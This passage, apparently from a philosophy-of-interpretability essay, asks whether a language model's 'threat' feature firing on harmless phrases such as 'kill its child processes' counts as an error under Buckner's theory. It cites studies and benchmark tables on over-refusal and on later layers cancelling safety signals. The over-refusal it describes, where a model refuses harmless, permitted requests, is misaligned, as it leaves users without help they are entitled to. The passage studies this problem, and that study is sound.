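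Explicit corrections had limited success too. Models read that a meeting was on Thursday, then that this was wrong and the meeting was on Monday. In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" in a later sentence were 1.8 to 10 times as high as when Thursday had been the day of some other event. So if a user explains that "process" means a program, the old firing may still affect the conversation.

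However, an active feature for a rejected reading isn't always a mistake. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found that features for both readings of such sentences were active at once. A model that gives some weight to each reading hasn't settled on the wrong one. Hanna and Mueller also found that models don't reuse these features to answer follow-up questions, so a correct answer doesn't show that the feature behind the misreading has changed.

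A better test would continue the conversation after the user's explanation with a question like "and how do I kill its child processes?" If the threat feature did not fire this time, the explanation would have changed how it responds to new text. These experiments concerned grammar and simple facts, and did not track a threat feature this way.

Even a clear change in firing might not be a correction, because the model's role or goal may have changed instead. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day", so that the probe wouldn't just track which answer the model was supposed to give. The probe's scores still reversed during some conversations. After a role play about chakras,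 for instance, it scored false answers on that subject as more factual than true ones, while its scores for basic science stayed roughly the same.

When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings flipped with each change of speaker, even though the speakers hadn't discovered a new mistake at every turn. Lampinen and colleagues think the readings follow the role the model is playing, but they didn't test whether the states behind these readings affect its answers.

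We can try to separate the two explanations by changing the evidence and the goal independently. In one conversation, the user explains that the process is a program. In another, the user says they are writing a play and welcome threats. If the threat feature becomes less active only in the first conversation, it is probably responding to evidence about threats. If it becomes less active in both, it may represent something closer to *text I should object to*.

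### Cancellation by later layers

A later layer could also cancel the signal before the model writes anything. The nearest evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which found that early layers tend to predict common words as statistical guesses and later layers heavily revise these guesses to fit the context. Networks can therefore replace a poor early prediction, but predicting a common word isn't the same as misclassifying a message.

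Experiments on refusals give less reason to think that later layers correct errors. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama 2's activations for harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky. The two groups looked distinct at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in deeper layers. This overlap doesn't prove that the network has lost the distinction, since the plot leaves out most dimensions. But it fits the finding in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

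Later layers can also cancel a correct signal. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 20 detected danger in 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model nevertheless answered harmfully. In some cases, skipping or running a single later layer reversed the outcome. Cancellation alone therefore does not show that an early signal was false. These studies examined predicted words, whole activation patterns and probes, but did not follow one labelled feature from a firing on harmless text to its cancellation.

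Suppose we found a later layer that cancels the threat feature's response to questions about software. One reader of the dialogue suggested that a network may contain circuitry that catches a detector's errors, in which case the detector can be faulty without the whole model being wrong. An opponent can reply that the feature only ever meant *possible threat* and the later layer ruled that possibility out, so no error occurred.

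*Possible threat* needs a minimum probability, though, because almost any text could be a threat. If a missed threat is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, as assumed earlier, that minimum would be about 9%. The feature might then be right to fire at "how do I kill", when the next word could be a name, but it would be wrong to fire after "process", when the words so far leave almost no chance of a threat.

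We could also remove the cancelling layer and see how the model responds. An outright refusal would suggest that the remaining layers treat the signal as a settled classification, while a weaker response, such as asking what the user means, would fit the reading *possible threat*. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the layers were trained together and the remaining ones may rely on the missing one to filter the signal.

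Cancellation also differs from the revision in Buckner's theory because the feature doesn't change and will fire again on the next such question. A reliable cancelling layer even makes a change less likely, because once the false signal stops affecting the output, it no longer raises the loss, and training no longer tends to remove it. By the future-selection standard, adding a component that cancels the error would make the firing correct, which seems a serious weakness of that standard.

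### Further training

Developers can change the feature itself by training the network further, but for Buckner not all training counts as the system correcting itself. He excludes learning in which a teacher supplies the right answer, because the explanation would then depend on what the teacher already knows. Pre-training on ordinary text comes close to the kind of learning he allows, since each prediction is checked against the actual next word. Fine-tuning on approved replies trains the network to meet a standard set by the people who approved them.

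Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones, and 100 harmless ones that sound risky, each paired with a suitable reply. The table gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that two of the models answered.

| Test | Gemma 7B, before | Gemma 7B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 70% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
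| OR-Bench-Hard | 62% | 58% | 26% | 66% |
| PHTest | 86% | 85% | 55% | 91% |
| OKTest | 64% | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| CoCoNot | 77% | 81% | 72% | 88% |

Llama improved on every test, but Gemma got slightly worse on two of them. Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the harmful examples. For a risky-sounding harmless prompt, a small training step on harmful examples changes the log-odds of refusing rather than answering by approximately

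η (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful

Here η is the step size, and each g is the gradient of the loss for the reply or examples named. In Llama 2, the gradient from harmful examples was more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer, so learning to refuse harmful requests also made the model more likely to refuse harmless ones. When the researchers changed the training to weaken this link and separate the two groups' activations, Gemma answered 92% of the XSTest prompts and 70% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

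Safety training can also create new false alarms. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that happens to appear in harmful examples. The models' activations were closer to these triggers on harmless requests they refused than on harmless requests they accepted.

Whether training "would" act against a firing therefore depends on which training the developers choose. An animal's surroundings largely determine what it learns next, but a developer could train the same network on crime reports or software manuals and push the feature towards different contents. These experiments measured refusals and overall activations, which can change even if the threat feature fires as before. To apply Buckner's theory, researchers would have to record the feature's activation on the same 290 inputs before and after training and see which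 firings disappeared.

The least arbitrary choice is probably to continue the training that produced the feature, with the same data and loss. But this may change nothing, even if the firings on figures of speech increase the loss. In the earlier example of gradient descent, training had converged with the 200 benign firings remaining. Buckner denies ambitious contents to an agent that can't improve even when given strong evidence of its mistakes. A defender of *threat* can reply that this network could improve if it had a spare connection carrying information about software, and that the definition concerns what would happen if learning revised the feature. This is reasonable, but we then have to say which changes to the network are allowed, because a large enough change could make the feature track almost anything.

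These firings are correct by the future-selection standard, because there will be no further selection against them. But each one still makes the model's predictions worse than they would be if the feature were less active, so they are mistakes by the prediction standard. The prediction standard is more plausible here, since the firings persist only because the network cannot easily remove them without weakening its response to threats.
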